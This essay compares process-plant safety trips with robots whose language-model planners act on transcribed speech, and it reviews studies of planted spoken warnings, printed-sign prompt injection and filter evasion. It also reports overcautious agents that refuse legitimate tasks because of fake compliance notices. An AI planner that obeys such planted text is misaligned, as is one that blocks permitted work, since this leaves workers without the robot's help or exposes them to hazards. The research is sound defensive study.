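# Independent safety trips in process plants as a model for robots whose language-model planner hears alarms

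## Which two systems are being compared?

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings an industrial process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Oil refineries, chemical works, paper mills and power stations use these systems. Engineers keep the SIS separate from the process controller, which runs the plant in normal operation. When the SIS shuts something down without a decision by an operator or the process controller, engineers call it a trip.

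Some newer robots stop in a very different way. A planner chooses what the robot does next. The planner is a vision-language model, meaning a neural network that takes images and text together as input. Speech-to-text software transcribes whatever the robot's microphone picks up, and the planner receives this transcript, or audio text, along with the camera image and the task. If somebody shouts "stop", the robot halts because the planner processed the transcribed word and selected a halt from the available actions.

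### Pressure rises in a vessel

Picture a vessel of reacting liquid with a feed pipe at the top. It normally runs at 10 bar, and one morning the pressure starts to climb. (The pressures in this example are invented.)

When the pressure rises, the process controller acts first. It reads a pressure transmitter, compares the reading with the target and sends a signal to narrow the feed control valve, which is usually enough to correct the pressure. The standards call this system the basic process control system, or BPCS. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says companies normally design it for flexible operation and "to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents". HSE adds that accidents often start with a failure of this system. If the control valve has jammed open, for example, the controller's signal has no effect and the pressure keeps rising.

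An alarm sounds in the control room at 12 bar. Unlike a trip, an alarm relies on a person to judge and respond. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists what an alarm must include if a company wants to count it as protection against a major accident: sensing components, an annunciator (the horn, lamp or screen), a non-automated response by the operator, and the output elements through which the operator acts. Our operator might cut the heating, close the feed by hand, or check a second gauge first because the transmitter gave a bad reading last week. The operator is there to make such choices, but can also make them wrongly. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, a paper from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, contrasts relief valves and safety systems, which act automatically, with the operator's response, which it describes as manual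 and open to human error.

The safety system trips at 14 bar. A separate transmitter sends the pressure reading to a logic solver, the standards' name for the relay circuit or small computer that compares the reading with the limit. The logic solver then closes a second valve in the feed pipe, which shuts off the feed and puts the vessel in its safe state. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, an introduction from a maker of such equipment, gives the same order of events and describes the safety system as being there "just in case" the people and the process controller fail. Honeywell's training slides, *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017), draw the sequence as one line rising past an alarm level and then a trip level, with a mechanical shutdown as a further resort and an explosion (labelled "Boom") if everything fails.

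The vocabulary comes from IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. The definitions used here follow its 2003 edition, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009). A newer edition (IEC, 2016) has since replaced it and was amended in 2017. In the 2003 edition, each of the defences above is a protection layer, meaning any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation. Its diagram shows the layers as nested rings, with the process controller and its monitoring alarms in the middle. The next ring is prevention, which covers mechanical protection, alarms that an operator acts on, and the safety system. The mitigation ring outside it limits the damage once something has gone wrong. The plant's evacuation procedures and the emergency broadcasts to the neighbours are outside that.

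Most of the benefit hangs on the word "independent", and a little arithmetic shows how much. Chemical Processing's *Designing Instrumentation and Control for Process Safety* takes a process that would have one accident a year and adds five layers, each of which cuts the rate tenfold. Since 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000, the plant can now expect one accident in 100,000 years. But the multiplication is legitimate only if one layer's failure makes the next layer's failure no more likely. In symbols, P(A and B) must equal P(A) × P(B), and the standard calls failures that break this rule dependent. If the designer puts most of the five layers inside the process controller, one fault can remove them together. Chemical Processing then credits the whole arrangement with a factor of only 100, ten for the controller and ten for the mechanical protection. On paper the plant still has five safeguards,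 and it is a thousand times less safe than the first calculation suggested. The tenfold figures are round numbers, but the loss from sharing a box does not depend on their being exact. (The rules by which engineers establish independence are a subject of their own.)

### Somebody shouts "stop" in a warehouse

In June 2026 Amazon announced a new version of Proteus, its autonomous warehouse robot. The existing model moves carts that can weigh close to 400 kilograms. Employees will direct the new one in plain conversational language, with no programming interface. The Next Web's *Amazon's new Proteus robot takes plain-language orders, headed to Europe in 2027* (2026) describes talking to the robot as its selling point. Amazon is piloting the new version in its laboratories and plans to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Amazon's announcement describes the interface but not the software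 behind it, so the chain that follows comes from published research systems, and Proteus may work differently.

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) uses the example of a robot arm that sorts packages. A worker sees a hand too near the arm and shouts at the arm to stop. The microphone captures the sound, and speech-to-text software, running on the robot or on a remote server, turns it into text. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a working version of this step. Its speech module captures live audio, submits it to the transcription service AssemblyAI, polls for the result and publishes the recognised words to the software that runs the arm.

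Next the planner reads the text. In Steinberg and Gal's simulation of a household robot, the planner receives at each decision an image of the scene, the conversation so far, the current task and a transcript field, where a tag marks each line as audio and can label the speaker. It returns a short structured record containing an action's name, its parameters and a line of reasoning. The 25 available actions include navigating to a place, picking something up, alerting a human, acknowledging a message and stopping. The planner therefore selects stopping the same way it selects fetching a bottle.

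The simulation ends at the decision. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey by Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), describes the steps that follow in general. A translation module converts the planner's output into hardware commands, and the motors and grippers carry them out. The robot's perception feeds the result back to the planner, which can then correct its plan.

A recent system called Pixel shows these later steps in a physical robot. *Pixel* (2026) reports that the planner is Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the robot reaches over Google's programming interface. The planner receives the user's request, a list of skills with their descriptions, the rest of the current plan, and the latest image from the head camera. It may select only skills on the list (tidying the couch pillows and then fetching a snack, for example), and it may not write its own instructions for the layer below.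 Each skill has one fixed instruction, which a second, lower-level policy turns into movement. A local controller validates the planner's answers and manages their execution. This controller is part of the ordinary chain of control, not a safety controller, because its job is to process what the planner returns. A safety controller, as the term is used here, is a small, separately certified computer or relay circuit that can stop the robot whatever the planner returns.

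Not every robot that listens has this pipeline. *Late Breaking Results* (2026) presents a model that maps speech directly to robot actions, so there is no transcript to inspect or filter. The arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* does use a transcript, but adds a fixed rule that halts it as soon as the software detects the word "STOP" and lets it resume only when the user says "OKAY". That looks more like a trip, because a rule replaces a judgement. A plant engineer's first objection would probably be that the rule still depends on the same microphone and transcription service as every other command.

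### One decision-maker where the plant has three

The two examples line up part by part. The plant needs three columns and the robot one.

| | Plant: process controller | Plant: alarm and operator | Plant: safety system | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Pressure transmitter | Transmitter with an alarm limit | Separate pressure transmitter | Microphone, with the camera beside it |
| Channel | Signal to the controller | Horn or screen in the control room | Signal to the safety logic | Speech-to-text, then audio text |
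| Decision | Control program | Operator | Logic solver | Planner |
| Actuator | Feed control valve | Whatever the operator uses | Separate feed valve | Motion controller and motors |

The planner in the last column does all three of the plant's jobs. It chooses the next step of the task, as the process controller does; judges whether a warning is credible, as the operator does; and issues the stop, as the safety logic does. If something goes wrong with the planner, all three jobs go wrong together, which is how the plant lost its factor of a thousand.

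The plant's three decision-makers are less separate than they look in the table, because a company may count an operator's response to an alarm as part of the safety system. Under HSE's guidance, this happens when the company claims that the alarm reduces the risk by a factor of more than ten, and the alarm must then meet the standard for safety systems. The operator is still separate from the process controller. A robot may well have stop hardware that the table leaves out. Robots that work near people have had physical safety standards for years, and Steinberg and Gal confine their claims to the decision layer. The table's last column describes what happens to a spoken warning, and even a robot with an excellent emergency-stop button can handle one that way.

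The top row also contains a mismatch. A pressure transmitter measures the hazard directly, while a microphone picks up a report of it from a person or loudspeaker. The better counterpart in a plant is arguably the manual shutdown button, which the standard also provides for. Both let a person who has noticed something stop the machine. But a button can send only one message from one known place, while audio text can contain any sentence from anyone within earshot.

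### Missed hazards and false stops

A device that stops a machine can fail in two ways. It can fail to act when there is real danger (a missed hazard), or it can stop the machine when there is none (a false stop). In a plant, a false stop is called a false trip or, in the standards, a spurious trip. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a fault that could leave the safety system unable to act is a "dangerous failure", and one that could not is a "safe failure". The word "safe" is slightly misleading, since a false trip can halt a plant's production, and the same standard requires designers to specify a maximum allowable rate of spurious trips.

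A false trip is obvious at once because the plant stops, but a safety system that can no longer act can go unnoticed for months. In the usual arrangement, that failure causes harm only when the process or its controller also fails.

Reducing either missed hazards or false trips tends to increase the other. If the vessel's trip point is lowered from 14 bar to 12.5, the safety system will act earlier in a real emergency, but it will also sometimes trip when the controller would have coped. Suppose that two transmitters measure the pressure and that, independently of each other, each misses one real overpressure in 100 and gives a false alarm on one day in 100. If either can trip the plant, both miss a hazard only one time in 10,000, but false trips occur on about two days in 100. If both must agree, about two hazards in 100 are missed, and false trips occur on one day in 10,000. With a third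 transmitter, and any two of the three enough to trip the plant, both error rates are about three in 10,000. The additional independent evidence makes both rates lower than a single transmitter's, which adjusting the trip point could not do.

A robot that relies on audio text has trouble getting that evidence. Steinberg and Gal point out that a filter that deleted words like "stop" and "emergency" from the transcript would block planted warnings, but would also make the robot miss a worker's real ones. Telling the planner to distrust audio has the same drawback to a lesser degree. A real warning and a false one can use the same words, so the text alone cannot distinguish them. A camera can confirm a spill on the floor, but not a motor overheating inside its casing. False warnings can also be deliberate, since anyone who wants the work to stop can play one through a cheap speaker.

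The vessel's safe state is a closed valve, and most people would say a robot's is standing still. According to the standard, however, some processes are safe only under continuous control. A robot holding a heavy load above a person's foot is arguably one of them, and a false stop could itself be the hazard.

This comparison raises two questions. The first is whether engineers can separate a robot's safety stop from its planner as they separate a trip from a process controller, giving the stop its own sensors, logic and means of cutting the motion. If they can, the second is what should happen to the audio text. It could trigger the stop directly, as a trip signal does, go to a person, as an alarm does, or stay with the planner as one more piece of information about the world. Even with a separate stop, the second question would remain, because a worker may shout about a hazard that the robot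 has no sensor for, such as a rack of shelves beginning to lean toward it.

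## What goes wrong when a planner reads warnings from its microphone?

A planner that reads transcribed audio can stop for a false warning or keep going despite a true one. Steinberg and Gal tested for both errors in their simulated household robot. They use the term "semantic denial of service" for deliberately stopping or stalling a robot by feeding its planner false but plausible warnings. An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a server with traffic until it cannot respond, but this attack needs only a few words of everyday safety language in the transcript to make the planner choose an action that does not advance the task.

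### Fifteen phrases and four planners

The simulated robot does household jobs such as fetching a baby's bottle from the counter. An image generator produced its views of kitchens, garages, hallways and other rooms. At each decision point, the researchers placed one of fifteen phrases in the transcript field and recorded the action the planner returned. Eight phrases were requests to stop, five in English and three in Chinese. The other seven were reports of hazards such as smoke, a gas leak, an overheating motor or a spill. The researchers kept every phrase to five words or fewer and did not tune any to a particular model. They tested four planners: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B and OpenGVLab's InternVL3.5-38B.

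The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the robot stops outright. The disruption success rate also counts trials in which the robot raises a false alert or stalls, usually by acknowledging the message instead of taking the next step of its task.

Both scores depend heavily on which phrases are included. Across all models, prompts and ways of routing the audio, a bare "stop" halted the robot in 10.4% of trials. The most effective phrase, an order addressed to the robot, halted it in 33.9%, and a report of a cracked beam did so in only 1.7%. Steinberg and Gal compare defences using only the five most effective phrases, so the percentages in that comparison are much higher. Most of the difference between 4% in one table and 84% in another comes from the selection of phrases and prompts.

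### What the defensive prompts changed

A system prompt is the instruction that a developer gives a model before any conversation starts. Steinberg and Gal wrote seven for the robot. Six contain a defence, and the other is a friendly home-assistant prompt. The table below covers the five most effective phrases, and its disruption averages are simple means of the paper's figures for the four planners.

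| Instruction in the system prompt | Hard stops, average | Any disruption, average | Any disruption, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.6% | 72% | 96% |
| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 57.8% | 70% | 100% |
| Check the warning against the camera image | 30.6% | 50% | 86% |
| Slow down and alert the operator, but never stop on audio alone | 24.2% | 53% | 100% |
| Work through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 42% | 100% |
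| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 41% | 98% |
| Wait for three consistent signals within five seconds | 9.1% | 41% | 87% |

The best prompt cut hard stops by a factor of seven, from 67.6% to 9.1%. Disruption fell much less, from 72% to 41%. Qwen3-VL shows where the difference went. Under the prompt to distrust all audio, it stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it replied that it had noted the alert and would not act on it. That reply took up the turn in which the robot should have moved, so the total disruption was 98%. (The slow-down prompt gets a slightly unfair score here, because it tells the robot to alert the operator and the researchers then count the alert as disruption.)

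The 98% also overstates the attack's effect, because Qwen3-VL often stalls when nobody has planted a warning. Steinberg and Gal put the attack's net effect under this prompt at 31.5 percentage points, which implies that the robot stalled in about two-thirds of the trials without an attack. Elsewhere they give this model's baseline as 9.8% to 59.8%, and in another passage as 5% to 25%. These figures cannot all describe the same thing. If the net figure is right, false warnings account for about a third of the 98%, and most of the rest is stalling that would have happened under this prompt anyway.

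No prompt worked reliably across the four planners. The three-signal rule cut Gemini's hard stops from 71% to zero, but InternVL's only from 45% to 30%. The instruction to check the camera raised InternVL's hard stops to 71%, and the voice rule raised Qwen3-VL's from 84% to 94%. The voice rule was unlikely to work anyway, because a model cannot recognise a voice from a transcript. A voice check would have to happen before the words become text.

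The distrust prompt has a more serious drawback. Under it, all four planners responded to genuine hazards in fewer than 7% of trials, and GPT-5-Nano in just 0.6%, unsurprisingly, since the prompt forbids the model to act on any warning from the audio log. Steinberg and Gal do not compare the 7% with a matching figure for the undefended prompt, so it is hard to tell how much the distrust prompt lowered the response rate. They conclude more broadly that every prompt that reduced false stops also reduced the response to real hazards.

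There is a simple reason to expect that. When a true warning and a false one share their wording and the camera image looks the same, the planner receives identical input, so

P(stop | true warning) = P(stop | false warning)

whichever prompt it runs under. A prompt can raise or lower this shared probability, but it cannot make the two sides differ. Take the averages in the table. At 67.6%, such a planner would fail to stop for about a third of real emergencies. At 9.1%, it would fail to stop for about nine in ten. The plant engineer who moves a trip point up or down faces the same exchange, and gets out of it only by adding evidence.

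### What the camera can and cannot check

The planners seem to use the camera as extra evidence when they hear a warning. With all results pooled, a warning about an overheating motor stopped the robot in 10.9% of trials, compared with 2.4% for a spill on the floor and 2.0% for an approaching child. Steinberg and Gal suggest this is because the planner can look for a spill or a child in the camera image, but it cannot see that a motor is overheating, and nothing else in its input contradicts the warning.

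A gas leak is just as invisible, yet that warning stopped the robot in only 3.8% of trials. This may be because the planners tended to respond in other ways. The paper's appendix reports disruption for the arrangement where all speech shares one transcript. There the gas leak caused more disruption than any other phrase, at 59.0%, against 52.1% for the overheating motor and 23.6% for a spill. In most of those trials the planners alerted somebody or acknowledged the message instead of freezing. Alerting somebody counts as disruption here only because there is no gas. If the leak were real, it would arguably be the better response, and a plant would consider that the alarm had worked.

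This leaves the planner most exposed when the hazard is off camera, which is also when an independent warning would be most useful, since the robot may not need a person to shout about a hazard its camera already shows. A shout may be the only evidence of an off-camera hazard, and the planner has no way to check it.

### Two warnings from one loudspeaker

Steinberg and Gal also compared a single warning phrase with the same phrase repeated and with two or three different phrases, using only the six most effective phrases. The table gives the rate of hard stops.

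| Planner | One warning | Same one twice | Two different | Three different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 98.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 38.3% | 35.8% | 65.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.0% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 64.6% | 69.4% | 96.7% | 95.6% |

Repeating a warning did little to raise the rate, and for Qwen3-VL it cut the rate sharply. Adding a second, different warning raised the rate for every planner, though barely for Gemini. In this table, two different phrases were more effective than one repeated phrase for all four planners, but the ratios run from 1.03 for Gemini to 1.97 for Qwen3-VL, below the two to four times stated in the paper's introduction. Three different phrases produced the highest rate in this comparison, 98.3% for Gemini.

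Steinberg and Gal propose that the models treat different warnings as corroboration, which would be sensible if the warnings came from separate sources. Suppose each report is ten times as likely in a real emergency as in a false one. Two independent reports then multiply the odds of an emergency by 100. If one loudspeaker played both, the second adds almost no evidence, and the odds should rise only about tenfold. Engineers who combine sensors work carefully to rule out such shared causes, but a transcript does not show them.

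Some evidence supports this explanation. The planner writes a line of reasoning with each action, and Steinberg and Gal examined these lines from the trials where the robot stopped. The planner cited two or more kinds of signal in 63.0% of the lines when there were two different phrases, and in 46.1% when one phrase was repeated. After a repetition, it tended to mention the repetition itself as a sign of urgency. But a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its action, and the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis.

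Steinberg and Gal also considered a simpler explanation, that a second phrase just gives the attacker another chance to find one the model is sensitive to. To test this, they compared two stop commands with a stop command plus a hazard report. The mixed pair scored higher, 31.3% to 28.0%, and with three phrases the gap was 45.3% to 37.6%. They say this rules out the simpler explanation as the main cause. That seems too strong for a gap of three points, although the larger gap with three phrases appeared in all four models.

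Another test ran over four turns of conversation, in which the planner could see its own earlier answers. Without defenses, Qwen3-VL stopped on 87.0% of the turns that contained a false warning, and InternVL on 78.2%. The paper compares these with single-turn rates of 28.2% and 17.6% and concludes that conversation amplifies the attack three- or fourfold. It does not specify which phrases the longer test used. With the five most effective phrases, Qwen3-VL stopped 84% of the time in a single turn, so the amplification may be much smaller than reported. Either way, the planners did not learn to ignore the warnings within four turns.

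### A separate channel for the operator

How the words reach the planner also matters. Steinberg and Gal compared three arrangements. In the first, the operator's commands and everybody else's speech share one transcript. The second uses the same transcript but labels the operator's lines "verified" and the planted lines "unknown". The third gives the operator a separate text channel and leaves only ambient speech in the transcript.

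The separate channel reduced hard stops for every planner. Across all fifteen phrases and seven prompts combined, hard-stop rates ranged from 2.2% to 3.9%, compared with 6.7% to 12.2% with the shared transcript. Qwen3-VL improved most, from 12.2% to 3.0%. The labels helped less. They cut InternVL's rate from 11.8% to 4.9% but made almost no difference to GPT-5-Nano, and Gemini and Qwen3-VL stopped slightly more often with them.

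It is less clear why the separate channel helps, and nobody has distinguished between the possible explanations. The researchers attribute the effect to the audio tag, which they think gives a planted warning the authority of a sensor. But they also say that the planted warning carries that tag in all three arrangements and that only the placement of the operator's commands changes. A separate operator channel may lead the model to give less weight to everything else. Part of the effect may also come from pooling the prompts, since the distrust prompt tells the model to follow only the operator's text channel, which fits the third arrangement best.

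By a process plant's standards, this separation is only partial. The command and the warning travel by different routes but reach the same planner, which still halts for a few false warnings in every hundred. A designer can make this improvement for the price of a keypad or an app, and probably should, but it does not make the audio text a trip signal.

### Removing the safety training

Steinberg and Gal conclude that the weakness comes from a general habit of following instructions, which safety training reinforces but does not create. To check whether safety training had made the model too careful, they tested a version of Qwen3-VL whose weights somebody had edited to remove that training. The edited model stopped in 14.5% of trials and the original in 13.8%.

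That reading is reasonable for Qwen, the only model it is meant to cover. But the editing technique comes from research on how models refuse harmful requests, and refusing a request is not obviously the same behaviour as halting for a warning, so the edit could have removed the refusals and left the halting intact. The edit also failed as a remedy. The edited robot raised alerts or stalled in 65% to 95% of trials with no false warning, and its response rate to genuine hazards fell from 1.6% to zero.

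### From transcript to movement

Steinberg and Gal typed the phrases into the transcript rather than having anyone speak them, and the test ended when the planner named an action. They tested defences that a developer can write into a prompt, but not architectural ones such as a voice check before transcription, a separate classifier or a hardware interlock. Six prompts failed to solve the problem, but the results do not show whether a different design would.

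Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, covers some of the missing steps. The experiment uses ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, in which separate programs exchange messages over named channels. A text-to-speech program produced each sentence, and Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribed it. The planner, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, received the transcript, and its answer was turned into a speed command for a simulated wheeled robot. Each of the three test sentences contained an order to go to a zone other than the intended one, and the robot went there in 100%, 100% and 96.7% of runs, with 30 runs per sentence. The single failure was a time-out. Whisper's transcript of that sentence had a word error rate of 91.7%, but the planner still extracted the destination.

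These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Dorzhiev synthesised and transcribed three sentences once each, then gave a single planner model each transcript 30 times with its random sampling turned off, so the 90 runs mostly show that the software behaves consistently. The sentences also redirected the robot, and none was a false warning meant to stop it. The test does show that hostile speech can survive transcription and move the robot's wheels, which Steinberg and Gal had only assumed.

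False sensor data, by contrast, did stop Dorzhiev's robot. When invented range readings showed obstacles all around it, the planner halted in 30 runs out of 30. It did the same when the readings showed the way ahead clear and the other seven sectors blocked. An attacker needs access to the robot's internal network to do this, and Dorzhiev concedes that anyone with that access could drive the wheels directly. Still, the planner accepted a written description of its surroundings without checking it.

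False information that changes a robot's plan does not always change what the robot does. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted false facts about the scene in the text that three simulated robot systems gave their planner. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 99% of the plans changed as the attacker wanted, but the systems carried out only about 46%, because many plans required something out of reach or otherwise impossible. Such obstacles would prevent far fewer false stops, since a robot can nearly always stand still.

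Dorzhiev also built a filter. Its first stage looks for suspicious words and patterns, and passes anything doubtful to a second stage, a language model that judges whether the message is malicious. The filter blocked every attack of the kinds it was built for and none of 20 harmless commands. Against 19 disguised messages, it let through attacks in 58 of 570 trials, or 10.2%. Two of the 19 messages account for all 58 cases, succeeding in 30 and 28 of their 30 trials. One used a synonym missing from the word list and the other altered the spelling, so the first stage passed both as clean and the second never examined them. The 10.2% average therefore understates the risk from an attacker who finds such a message, since it can work almost every time.

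Even a perfect version of this filter would not solve the problem of false warnings, because it checks for signs that somebody is trying to override the robot's instructions, and a report of smoke contains none. Giving the planner the sound itself instead of a transcript does not obviously help either. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that process sound directly in phone-style assistants, and a stranger's hidden speech succeeded in 49% of trials on average.

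### Signs that a robot should and should not obey

Written signs raise the same difficulty. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, use the term trust-boundary confusion for an agent's inability to tell which text in its surroundings should override its user. They added short messages to images and gave the images to agents built on seven models. The messages included helpful ones, such as a notice that a table's paint was wet, and misleading ones, such as an order to drop whatever the robot was holding.

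The agents sometimes followed misleading messages and often ignored helpful ones. In one comparison without any defence, an agent based on GPT-5 followed none of the misleading messages, but only 3.7% of the helpful ones. It could read the text but left it out of its plans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed slightly more of the misleading messages (11.5%) than of the helpful ones (9.3%). GPT-4o did best, following 8% of the misleading messages and 65% of the helpful ones.

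Chang and colleagues then had a GPT-4o agent control a real robot arm. Asked to put a toy rabbit in a box, it went ahead despite a handwritten note that the paint was wet. In another trial, a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around", and the agent raised a safety alert and refused a legitimate request. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such errors occur. But the same model missed a real warning and obeyed something that was not a warning, and simply making it more or less cautious could not have fixed both errors.

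In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which signs work. They placed a printed note beside baskets into which a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables, photographed the table, and asked three models for a plan. Over 5,670 trials, including harmless control notes, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but notes written as a system message, an operator's order or a safety rule succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the user had worded the task.

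They also split each success rate into how often the model's reasoning mentioned the note and how often the model complied in those cases.

Success rate ≈ P(mentions the note) × P(complies, given that it mentions the note)

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767 = 0.27, and for Qwen3-VL 0.242 × 0.207 = 0.05. Qwen3-VL mentioned the notes somewhat less often, but the larger difference is that it usually did not follow them. It still stopped in 84% of Steinberg and Gal's undefended trials with the strongest phrases, so its low figure here does not make it a robust planner. The sorting notes were instructions to do the job differently, while the spoken phrases were orders to stop or reports of danger, and resistance to the notes evidently does not carry over to the phrases.

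Samarakoon and colleagues could stop the attacks completely by masking all text in the image. Simply telling the model to ignore written text cut the attacks' success rate to 6.7% on GPT-4o and 0.3% on Gemini. Neither defence harmed the sorting, but the sorting never required the robot to read anything. In a warehouse with labelled shelves, or a kitchen with a bottle marked as poison, masking could do harm by hiding text the robot needs. Chang and colleagues measured this kind of harm in a GPT-4o agent that edits images. Their filter removed every instruction it detected in a picture, and the agent then followed none of the messages, whether misleading or helpful.

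### Can a planner resist false warnings and still heed true ones?

Chang and colleagues report a defence that seems to avoid the trade-off. It calls a model three times, while the ordinary agent calls it once. The first call lists every message in the scene, the second classifies each as a legitimate constraint or a distraction, and the third produces a plan based on those classifications. Across their models, misleading messages succeeded 2.46% of the time on average, and most models followed more than 95% of the helpful ones.

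The result is impressive, but the test was easier than one with false alarms would have been. The helpful messages were mostly warnings and prohibitions, while the misleading ones were mostly new orders, so a judge can separate them by reading them. If someone had put a wet-paint sign on a dry table, its words would have matched the true sign exactly, and the judge would have had only the picture to go on. Steinberg and Gal's phrases are also hard to judge from their wording.

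Making the agent more careful does not help. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) tested software agents that handle documents and records by planting notices that a file was under an urgent compliance hold. The notices were even marked as unverified. With its usual prompt, Gemini 3 Flash completed the ordinary version of a task but failed the version with the notice in 9.8% of 51 task pairs. Adding a prompt that put caution first raised this to 86.3%. The same change raised the figure from 21.6% to 64.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 27.5% to 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Gemini's success on tasks without a notice stayed at 96% with both prompts, so a developer who tested only ordinary work would have seen no harm in the cautious prompt.

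Caution could also depend on wording rather than on the actual risk. In a smaller test, Xiao described the same legal hold in two ways, once in warning language and once as plain facts in the file's record. DeepSeek-V4-Pro held back in all seven tasks with the warning and in none with the facts. The other two models showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant, and the pattern was inconsistent in a second set of tasks. The worry is that a robot might respond less to a calm worker who says the rack is leaning than to a loudspeaker playing "emergency".

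Having a record to check against did help. Xiao labelled each piece of information with its provenance, the channel it came through, and told the agents to look for confirmation before stopping because of a warning from an untrusted source. If an official record or the document itself confirmed the warning, they were to stop. On 15 document tasks with false notices, Gemini completed 100%, up from 13% under the cautious prompt. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 33% to 73%. Xiao supplied correct labels, so the experiment does not show how a working system would establish provenance.

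Steinberg and Gal had also labelled their speakers, with little benefit for three of the four planners. The most likely reason for the difference is that Xiao's agents could check what they were told. In the document tasks, forging the label on a false notice hardly changed the results, because the agents compared the notice with the official approval record. When Xiao altered that record as well, the agents held back in 93% to 100% of tasks, which was correct given the evidence they had. The household robot had no equivalent record. To check a report of an overheating motor, it would have needed the motor's temperature from a sensor that the speaker could not influence.

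## How does a plant keep its safety trip apart from its controller?

A plant gives its safety system its own measurement to avoid relying on unchecked reports. In the pressure vessel described earlier, the safety system closes a second feed valve at 14 bar. The design is meant to prevent any controller fault from keeping that valve open.

The rules for separating a safety trip from its controller are in IEC 61511, and its two editions differ on some of them. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes the 2003 text in full. IEC sells the 2016 edition, but Ed Marszal reads much of it aloud, clause by clause, in Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025). Marszal has worked on the American committee behind the standard since 1994, and he runs Kenexis, which sells advice and software to the plants that have to comply.

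### One trip, from transmitter to valve

In the usual design, the trip begins at a pressure transmitter that only the safety system reads. If the controller and the safety system shared one transmitter and it stuck at 10 bar, the controller would keep feeding the vessel, and the safety system would read a normal pressure and do nothing. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of the older edition of the standard forbids sharing a device whose failure would both upset the process and disable the trip, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. According to Kenexis, engineers following the 2016 edition should prove numerically that the risk is acceptable, using a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

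Two transmitters can still fail together. Both connect to the same vessel, and if the liquid leaves deposits, they can plug both connections at about the same time. The standard therefore requires both separate hardware and an assessment of common causes of failure.

The older edition of IEC 61511 required each field device to have its own wires to the safety system, with a few exceptions, such as several switches in series that all monitored the same condition. The 2016 edition dropped this rule. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*, expects the effect to be negligible, because engineers had never counted this wiring as a source of failure in their calculations. This argument is weak, because leaving a part out of a calculation does not make it reliable. A better argument is that in most plants a broken wire stops the process.

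The signal goes to the logic solver, which compares it with 14 bar. The logic solver is often a safety PLC, a programmable industrial computer built for safety functions. In a redundant safety PLC, all the processors run continuously and compare their results. Process controllers often have a backup too, but Marszal insists that this differs from a safety PLC's redundancy. The backup takes over only if the main unit's failure is detected, so a unit with an undetected fault stays in control.

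The logic is also meant to be simple and predictable. Engineers grade a safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function reduces risk by a factor of between 10 and 100, a SIL 2 function by between 100 and 1,000, and so on. In the older edition, if a plant chooses a general-purpose logic solver for SIL 2 work based on its track record, an assessment must show that the device uses no artificial intelligence. This rule covers only one way of selecting equipment at one grade, but it suggests that the committee was wary of logic whose behaviour an assessor cannot list in advance.

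A logic solver rarely runs only trips. It may also compare the valve's actual position with the commanded one and raise an alarm if they differ. The 2016 edition permits such extra functions, but if a failure in one could disable a trip, that function must meet the same grade as the most demanding trip it could disable.

Finally, the logic solver closes a shutdown valve. The vessel has this valve in addition to its control valve because a jammed control valve can itself raise the pressure. One shutdown valve may serve several trips. On a fired heater (a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes), high fuel pressure, low fuel pressure and low airflow may all close the same fuel valves, which must then meet the requirements of the strictest trip.

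The separation extends to the people and their tools. Engineers load programs into the logic solver from an engineering workstation. In 2007 Control Global, a trade magazine, recommended giving the safety system its own workstation, with the computer in a locked cabinet. According to the magazine, the controller handles more than 90% of a plant's signals and the safety system less than 10%. If both shared a workstation, most of the people using it would have no reason to touch the trips, and any of them could change one by accident.

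### A cut wire stops the plant

While the vessel runs normally, the safety system holds the feed open. An electric current keeps a small solenoid valve in position, which lets compressed air through to hold the shutdown valve open against a spring. To trip, the logic solver switches off the current. The air then escapes and the spring closes the shutdown valve.

Engineers call this de-energise-to-trip, and Marszal says it is by far the most common design. Its advantage is that many faults have the same effect as a trip. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* lists power loss, cable failure, controller failure and signal interruption. Rockwell Automation's *Studio 5000 Logix Designer* manual describes a safety controller that sets all its outputs to zero when it detects a fault. The controller also sets the inputs from a faulty module to zero, so the program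 must treat a zero as a reason to stop.

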